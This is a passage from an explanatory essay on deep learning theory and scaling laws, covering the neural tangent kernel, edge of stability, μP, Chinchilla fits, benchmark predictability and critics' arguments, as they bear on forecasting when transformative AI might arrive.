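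These reasons suggested that training might fail but did not prove that it must. In practice it often succeeds easily, and the networks of Zhang and colleagues reached almost perfect training accuracy even on random labels. To find out why, theorists have simplified networks until they can calculate how training will go.

### Deep linear networks

An ordinary network bends its signals between layers, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the bends, and each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters:

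f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

Multiplying all the matrices together gives a single matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network represent anything new. They do change how it learns, because the loss depends on products of parameters and is no longer convex.

Saxe and colleagues solved the case of two matrices. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong pattern, and the difference between two kinds of finch a weak one. If u is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, and u₀ is its small starting value, then

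u(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is 1/η, where η is the learning rate, or step size, in gradient descent. The curve is S-shaped, with a long plateau followed by a quick rise to s, and the curves for stronger patterns rise earlier. If u₀ is one millionth, for example, then at t = 1.9τ the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 but less than a hundredth of one percent of a pattern of strength 1. It has learned half of the weaker pattern at t = 6.9τ.

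Local minima are not a problem here. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such a network has none above the lowest loss, only saddle points, where the loss surface is level but some direction still leads down.

The formula is exact when the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning rate is very small and the starting parameters are specially arranged. Simulations with ordinary random starting values came close to it. So did a nonlinear network on one artificial task with 32 inputs, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depended on the task. Simon and colleagues report that realistic networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. But nobody can use the formula to calculate when a language model will learn long division. The theory of deep linear networks is a long way from the "gold standard" that *Neural networks* (2023) describes, which would give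 the exact training and test error at every moment for networks of any depth and data of any structure.

### The neural tangent kernel

Theorists can instead keep the bends and simplify how the output depends on the parameters. As long as the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation works:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The term ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for x changes when each parameter moves slightly. Multiplying the lists for two inputs, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the neural tangent kernel:

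K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

When a training step corrects the output for one photograph, it also shifts the output for another if the kernel K is large for the pair, and leaves it unchanged if K is zero. K therefore determines how the approximate network generalises from its training examples to new ones.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that K stops changing during training as the layers become infinitely wide, so the approximation holds throughout. The loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs rather than its parameters, and under some further conditions training reaches its minimum. With the usual squared error, each component of the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of the matching component of the kernel. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) counts the kernel among the most successful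 tools for analysing how networks train and generalise. By combining the kernel with statistics of the data, theorists can accurately predict the average test error of networks in this regime.

However, the limit leaves out feature learning, which is essential to deep learning. Each hidden unit's response to a given input barely changes during training, so the network relies on whatever random features it had at the start. Researchers define feature learning differently, but every definition requires these responses to change. Because kernel networks cannot adapt their features, the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

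For language models, the straight-line approximation may work best during fine-tuning, when developers take a model trained on a huge amount of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the approximation nearly holds at that stage. By then, though, the model has learned most of its features.

### Lazy and rich training

Whether a network learns features can depend on a single number. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant, α. With α at 30, tiny changes in the parameters were enough to correct the output and reduce the loss. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, with α at 0.1, the parameters had to move a long way, and they gathered around the directions that the three target units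 respond to.

The same choice arises for infinitely wide networks. If the final layer is scaled down by the square root of the width, training is lazy and the neural tangent kernel describes it, but if it is scaled down by the width itself, training is rich and the features keep changing. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features, and the kernel theory leaves out feature learning because of how theorists took the limit.

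Theorists have also proved that feature learning reduces the number of examples needed in some artificial problems, where the input has many dimensions but only a few directions in it affect the answer. A network needs fewer examples than a kernel method in these problems because it finds those directions. Each proof covers a narrow type of problem, and Simon and colleagues know of no unified framework for networks that are both deep and nonlinear, as every language model is.

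### The edge of stability

Researchers discovered other regularities by measurement, before anyone could derive them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. The reason for measuring it is easiest to see with a single parameter and a loss shaped like a perfect bowl of curvature a. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance from the bottom by

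1 − ηa

With a step size η of 0.01 and a curvature a of 150, the multiplier 1 − ηa is −0.5, so each step moves the parameter to the other side of the bowl but half as far from the bottom. With a curvature of 250, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step lands further away than the last. The boundary between the two outcomes is a = 2/η, or 200 in this example.

When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, at which point the parameters began to swing back and forth and the loss spiked. If the loss were a bowl, training would then have broken down. Instead, the sharpness hovered at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss went on falling, though unevenly. The pattern held across many architectures and tasks. Very small steps avoided the boundary but made training on CIFAR-10 impractically slow. In one such run, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to more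 than 2,200.

Theorists have since explained part of this. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe a more general account. The curvature of a real loss varies from place to place, and once the swings grow large enough, they push the parameters towards flatter regions. Its predictions closely match the paths that realistic networks take. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the sharpness of a realistic network rises in the first place.

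The original finding also concerns gradient descent that uses all the training data at every step, which developers almost never do. They train language models on one small batch of data at a time, usually with a more elaborate training rule. With plain gradient descent on small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value. Simon and colleagues think the newer account can be extended to such methods, but so far it covers them only in special cases.

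### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Theory has come closest to the daily work of building language models in the choice of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers fix before training. Engineers usually find good values by trying several, but they can't afford to train a very large model many times. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings, but the best learning rate changes with size. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), it shifted about tenfold as the width of a network grew from 256 units to 8,192.

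The shift comes from the way a wide network adds up its signals. The output is a sum over n hidden units. At the start, the n terms are random and mostly cancel out. After a single training step, the changes point the same way, so they accumulate, and the output grows with n. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this by adjusting the starting values and learning rate of each layer according to its width:

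η = η₀ · width^c

Theory gives the exponent c for each kind of layer, and engineers find η₀ by experimenting on a small model. For hidden layers trained with Adam, a training rule widely used for language models, c is −1, so a network sixteen times as wide needs one sixteenth of the learning rate in those layers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the main training run. So at least one design decision in large language models can follow from mathematics. Venky1024's second premise, that experts have no first-principles explanation of the models' success, is therefore too sweeping. But μP only reduces the compute needed to prepare a training run, and doesn't predict what the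 finished model will be able to do.

The proof also covers only what happens as width grows without limit. Yang, Hu and colleagues had only experiments on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to support using the method across depth, batch size, training time and text length. Settings that prevent overfitting did not carry over. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in practice, since real networks are much narrower than the limit assumes. Researchers have extended μP to depth, but two ways of scaling the layers lead to different results in transformers, and it is unclear which is more important.

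Mathematics has also clarified an older rule of thumb that plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path if engineers double both the learning rate and the batch size and take half as many steps. Theorists can derive this by treating training as a continuous random process. For optimizers like Adam, the same approach implies that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

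### Singular learning theory and interpretability

Singular learning theory, which builds on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work, treats learning as a form of Bayesian statistics. Its proponents see training as a series of abrupt transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss. Simon and colleagues regard the approach as another way to pursue their own goal, a predictive theory of training.

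Mechanistic interpretability starts from a trained network and tries to identify the features it represents and the circuits that combine them into algorithms. Researchers have applied it directly to large models, which most of the mathematics cannot yet handle, and have found many recognisable mechanisms in them. But the work remains largely qualitative, and it has focused more on what a network has learned than on why training produced it. Simon and colleagues liken interpretability to biology and their own programme, which they call learning mechanics, to physics.

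### The case for a coming theory

Physicists had equations for simple systems, such as the hydrogen atom, long before they could handle complicated ones, and Simon and colleagues think deep learning is at a similar stage. Deep learning theorists have an advantage over most scientists because they can record every parameter at every step of training and repeat any experiment. Experiments have already revealed regularities that need explaining, including scaling laws, whose exponents nobody can derive for realistic models.

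Some newer evidence concerns similarities between networks. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If systems this different end up alike, a theory might ignore most of their details. However, the strength of the resemblance depends on the measure, and researchers have not agreed on one.

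The fourteen researchers have an interest in promoting a theory of deep learning. They are asking others to join the field, and two of them, Jeremy Cohen and Arthur Jacot, led the work on the edge of stability and the neural tangent kernel, respectively. They therefore have little reason to exaggerate how much is missing, so their assessment of the theory's current state is more credible than their hopes for its future.

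They expect a theory to solve ten open problems within the next decade. One is to find a solvable model of deep, nonlinear networks. Another is to make precise the common belief that real networks approximate infinitely large ones. A third is to explain why training rules such as Adam, which developers depend on, consistently do better than plain gradient descent on large language models. The ten-year estimate is itself an expert forecast, based on recent progress rather than on a calculation of how hard the problems are.

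### The doubters

Able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the practical successes are recent and have given theorists new phenomena to study, and that many more researchers now work on the problem. These points show that past failure isn't decisive, but not that a compact theory exists.

A related doubt is that the systems that theorists understand are too primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues largely accept this and expect the work to take a long time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories", such as μP, of separate parts.

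Jeffares and van der Schaar complain instead that theorists spend too much effort on curiosities. They counted 389 papers at three leading conferences in 2024 that mentioned double descent, grokking or the lottery ticket hypothesis. Grokking occurs when a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Researchers had seen it mainly in small artificial datasets and had failed to reproduce it in realistic settings. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned equally well alone, seems to be true but has not led to a practical method. Jeffares and van der Schaar would like theorists to keep studying such puzzles, but to use them to test broad theories instead of inventing a separate explanation for each.

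Other critics say the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, while Simon and colleagues want both. The random-label experiment considerably strengthens the critics' objection, because it changed only the link between images and labels and kept the images, the network and the training rule the same. A complete explanation of why a network generalises must include the structure of the data, and theorists have no adequate description of that structure for photographs or language.

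The objection most relevant to forecasting is that a theory of individual training steps may never explain a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers will have to study deep learning at several levels, much as physics, biology and psychology all contribute to understanding people. Learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's abilities and goals, so even if it succeeds, a forecaster might still be unable to calculate which abilities a larger model will have or where deep learning will stop improving.

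Some doubters think that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and they argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. But if Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated by 2028 or 2029, most of the decade that Simon and colleagues allow for their open problems will come after that. Advanced AI could then be built without a theory of deep learning and go on to produce one.

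## Can the abilities of larger models be predicted without a full theory?

Engineers can predict a larger model's loss without a theory of deep learning. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. AI companies use these curves, called scaling laws, to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. But nobody defines transformative AI by its loss, so to estimate a timeline, a forecaster has to predict loss from compute, success at particular tasks from loss, and the effect on the world from success at those tasks.

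### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the loss at the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
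- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly.
- A and α determine how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

The second and third terms are power laws. With α at 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size term by about 2.2, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to ten billion or from a hundred billion to a trillion. This regularity makes the formula useful for extrapolation.

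Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

If both the model and its data are ten times larger, the last two terms shrink to 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the improvement takes a hundred times as much compute.

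The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical p of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16 percent. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the model can write a working program.

### Different constants from the same experiments

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit had a higher floor (1.82 instead of 1.69) and a higher data exponent β (0.37 instead of 0.28).

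The difference had two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula noticeably worse. More importantly, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers on the 2022 work confirmed this. The same fault had also made the confidence intervals very narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

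The table compares the predictions of the two sets of constants.

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion and 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The predictions are close for a model the size of Chinchilla but differ more for larger models. At 700 billion parameters, ten times Chinchilla's size, the 2022 constants predict a loss slightly below the floor in the 2024 fit, although that floor has a standard error of 0.03. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the smaller training runs and got a floor of 1.91, higher than either earlier prediction for the 700-billion-parameter model.

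The constants also affect how developers should use their compute. The 2022 constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the 2024 constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their two other methods for choosing the ratio agreed with the later fit.

These disagreements are small compared with what the formula gets right. All three fits describe a smooth decline with diminishing returns, and none predicts a sudden halt. But they all assume the same shape, so refitting the constants would not reveal whether the curve bends beyond the range of the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns against treating scaling laws like the laws of physics, which have centuries of precise experiments behind them.

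### Why the curve might be a power law

A theory of scaling would have to explain why the loss follows a power law and what sets the exponents α and β. Both questions are still open. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of unsolved problems, lists them among the subjects theorists should work on, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) notes that this uncertainty makes future scaling harder to predict.

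One proposal concerns the dimension of the data. Photographs contain many pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways, so they lie close to a surface with some smaller number of dimensions, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat training as fitting a function on such a surface. A model with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model's error within a patch grows with the square of the width, and the loss with the square of the error, then

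L ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 would mean that d is about 12. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship in small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could choose d. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended this approach and separated the conditions in which the exponent depends on the details of the data from those in which it does not.

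Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested instead that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), then after the model has learned n skills, the loss from all the rarer ones adds up to an amount proportional to n^(−a). The loss therefore falls as a smooth power law even if the model acquires each skill abruptly. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that the skills of real language models have roughly the frequencies this argument assumes.

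A third explanation relies on geometry. Language models represent more features, such as words and concepts, than they have dimensions to store them in, which researchers call superposition. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so any further features have to overlap and interfere with others. The typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the model's width halves the interference.

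Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, showed in a toy model that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, its loss falls in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of data, where m is the number of dimensions. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the toy model has no transformer layers, and its results come from simulations rather than an exact solution.

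### Deriving an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate an exponent. According to the paper, no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. The new theory covers the case where data, rather than model size or compute, limits performance, and it needs two measurements of the text.

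The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that its strength falls roughly as n^(−c). A model has to detect this link in a limited sample of P tokens, where random noise has a size of about 1/√P. The link stands out from the noise only up to the distance at which the two are equal:

n ∝ P^(1/(2c))

The second measurement is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when the model can see more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the distance from the first step gives the scaling law:

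L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2c))

where L∞ is the loss with unlimited data. More data helps because it lets the model use words from further back.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | c | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

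On TinyStories, ten times as much data should let a model use context 3.7 times as long and cut the avoidable loss by about 35 percent. Without adjustment, the predicted exponents agreed well with the losses of models trained from scratch.

The prediction still depends somewhat on training. Counting every possible passage of text is infeasible, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ describes the text and not the network. The larger limitation is scale. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues say they do not know whether the theory holds at that scale.

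In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) think the exponents at that scale are the same for almost any text. On their account, the data exponent is close to 1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the next token, softmax makes the slopes of the loss vanish at a particular rate, so learning slows in the same way whatever the data. The data and architecture would change only the coefficients, such as A and B in the Chinchilla formula.

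The two estimates for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore fitted the training curves of four models from the open Pythia family without fixing the exponent, and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. They hypothesize that Cagnetta's theory describes early training and theirs describes later training. That could be right, but they left undertrained Chinchilla models out of their fit.

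A long forecast would depend heavily on which of these theories is right. Halving the avoidable loss that comes from limited data takes eight times as much data if the exponent is 1/3, but about 136 times as much if the exponent is 0.141, as predicted for WikiText. Liu and Gore also argue that pre-training is limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of new text, so developers might keep improving models by reusing data. The data shortage that some forecasters expect around 2030 would then be less of an obstacle.

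### From loss to ability

OpenAI used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4's performance before the model had finished training. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with about 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted the average score on a set of programming problems, HumanEval, from models trained with 1,000 times less. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that, as the report acknowledged, performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

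Researchers have disagreed about whether abilities can be predicted. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where smaller models perform no better than chance on a test and larger ones suddenly do well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness could come from how researchers scored the tests.

Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy per step rises steadily to 80, 90 and then 95 percent, its success rate on the task jumps to 11, 35 and 60 percent. A researcher who scored the steps separately would have expected the improvement.

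Schaeffer's explanation does not cover every case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained sudden under other ways of scoring. Under the skills model of Michaud and colleagues, an ability could also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Even where a gradual score exists, a forecaster has to know which one to track and how high it must rise before the whole task succeeds. Nobody has a list of the steps for a task as complicated as running a research project.

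### How predictable are benchmark scores?

Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results for 46 benchmark tasks. They applied a simple transformation to the loss and checked whether performance then followed a straight line, which is easy to extend. It did on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The trend could also depend on choices that seem unimportant. In one comparison, models trained on two collections of web text answered questions about a passage. Which collection seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer programs. In another comparison, performance on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

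These results rule out a general rule that lower loss brings proportionally better performance. Some of the 61 percent of tasks that did not fit this rule may still be predictable, because they might follow a different curve or show a clear trend over a wider range of models. For example, the laboratory that found the clean trend in common sense found no trend on another test, but only because its models were too similar in loss. The trend was clearer in the other laboratory's models, which covered a wider range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability if developers keep the pre-training data the same, even when they change the model's size or architecture. But developers are unlikely to keep the data the same over several decades.

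Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, got better forecasts by leaving out the loss. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a direct relationship between training compute C and accuracy Q on each of twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A/C^α

where the constants A and α are different for each benchmark. If ten times as much compute halves the right-hand side, for example, a model with 50 percent accuracy improves to 71 percent, and with another tenfold increase to 84 percent. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was two percentage points. The worst was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy gave errors about three times as large in a similar comparison, because mistakes in the first step carried over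 into the second.

This is good evidence that scores on familiar benchmarks can be predicted over a short range. If training compute keeps growing more than fourfold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes less than a year and a half. But the method works only once a model scores clearly above chance, so it can't predict when an ability will first appear. It also depends on the training data. Models that the team trained on web text alone stayed near chance in programming and mathematics.

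Forecasters may not need a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how other networks would improve, using their earlier scores and their losses on individual tokens. The predictor's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. This shows that prediction can improve without an explanation. However, the predictor still needs a benchmark and some early scores, which nobody has for abilities that no model yet shows.

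### Reinforcement learning has ceilings

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, so the Chinchilla formula does not cover it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of how its results grow with compute, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems that a model solved:

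R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model makes half its total gain, and s determines how steep the curve is. In the largest test, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 processor hours of a run and extended to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling.

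The ceiling depended on technical choices. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings than other methods. A plateau in one company's results is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general has reached its limit.

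The forecasts also concern problems much like those used in training, since Khatri and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. Higher scores on these problems usually came with higher scores on other tests, but not always. In training runs that processed few problems at a time, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

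*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found in October that most training runs end long before the plateau is visible. Over the observable part of the curve, a simple logarithmic formula with no ceiling fits about as well as the S-curve. Both reliably predicted performance in mathematics for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but their predictions in programming and planning varied more. Doubling compute is a small increase in this field. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3.

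### How far the predictions reach

The link from compute to loss is the most predictable. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated across a factor of about 10,000 in compute, and rival fits of the Chinchilla data predict losses within about 0.1 of each other at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. That accuracy depends on developers keeping the same kind of model and data. How much compute they will be able to buy is a separate question about chips, electricity and investment.

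Benchmark scores are predictable over a much shorter range. Cotra's lowest anchor for training a network about the size of the brain is 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Covering that distance with the Apple team's method would take more than five successive extrapolations of the length they tested, with no new measurements in between. METR avoids the step from loss to ability by plotting ability, measured in time horizons, directly against time, but the trend can't show how long the inputs behind it will keep growing.

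The final step, from test scores to economic effect, depends on judgement. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026 still correctly predicted that GDP would barely change. Naam found that models' time horizons on real research work were more than thirty times shorter than their general capability scores implied. No scaling law predicts how much of that difference will disappear as models improve, or how quickly companies will reorganise their work around them, so forecasters have to estimate both.

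Venky1024's third premise was that experts without a theory have little to go on except the progress that anyone can see. This is wrong for loss, because a company can use a series of small models to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. The premise is also too strong for established benchmarks over the next year or so. It is much closer to the truth for the qualitatively better kind of AI that Venky1024 had in mind, because researchers can't fit a curve to an ability that no model has begun to show.

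## Are there reasons to think that deep learning cannot get there?

Nobody has a theory showing that deep learning will lead to transformative AI. This makes success uncertain, but it is no reason to expect failure. Critics who want to argue directly for a late date need a stronger argument. They have tried, for example, to identify an ability that deep learning can't acquire and to prove that machines can't learn human behaviour from data.

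### Symbols and rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning needs to be combined with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. For example, the rule "if A and B are both true, then A is true" holds whatever A and B stand for. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that neural networks recognise patterns well but make stupid errors, and that a model can get better at predicting words without understanding them any better.

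In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) reviewed his earlier essay point by point and judged almost all of it still true or still undecided. He graded himself leniently. For example, he wrote that driverless cars had no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Many of his other points, such as the errors and toxic language of GPT-3, described the systems of the time, so they are weak evidence about what later systems could do.

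The argument about symbols can be tested, because it implies that networks should have the most trouble with subjects that follow strict rules. Another critic, who in 2022 put the chance of AGI by 2043 close to zero, gave two examples. GPT-3 had failed to apply the rule about A and B when A was the absurd claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A model trained only on older programs could not know about syntax that Python's developers proposed in 2018, whereas a programmer could look it up.

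Neither example proved to be a lasting obstacle. Models can now look things up too, because developers let them read documentation while they work. Models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, which are as rule-bound as any subject.

Marcus could fairly reply that the systems behind this progress are not pure neural networks. Coding agents run the programs they write, and developers use ordinary software to check answers during training. In 2024 he cited AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoning program, as evidence for hybrids. But programs that manipulate symbols have existed since the 1950s. If they are what deep learning lacks, engineers already have them, and Marcus's argument bears more on how AGI will work than on when it will arrive. He claims that AGI needs a paradigm shift, not that it is impossible.

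### Memory and a model of the world

In October 2022 one critic put the chance of AGI by 2050 below 1 percent, mainly because neural networks had no working memory, which the critic defined as the ability to recall observations from beyond a single step of training. The critic also objected that few new network designs had lasted, and that the only rigorous definition of general intelligence describes something no computer could run. The critic thought these problems had a "slim" chance of being solved and took that to mean 1 percent, without calculating it.

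Language models still do not normally change their parameters as they work. But an agent can write notes to a file and read them hours later, which arguably meets the critic's definition, and leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once. The harder problem is continual learning, in which experience changes a system permanently, so that it doesn't have to keep rereading its notes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists continual learning among the abilities that a panel of AI researchers found missing in early 2025, along with long-term planning, causal reasoning and memory for particular events. Agents now complete much longer tasks, so planning has clearly improved since then. But this is little evidence of progress on continual learning, because a model starts each task with no experience of the project.

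Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how physical things behave. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he predicted that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

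Later language models answered that question correctly, so text evidently contains more physics than LeCun expected. Describing a moving table is still much easier than clearing one, and robots remain far behind programs that work with text. But LeCun wants to train neural networks to predict what happens in the physical world, for instance from video, which is also deep learning. If he is right, companies are investing in the wrong kind of network, but the right kind could still be less than fifty years away.

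### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, objects that most benchmarks reward skills a model has already practised. He thinks intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system learns new ones. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure that efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People found most of the puzzles easy, while language models did very badly for several years. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent.

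ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive games instead. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The foundation published the scores below in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
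| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

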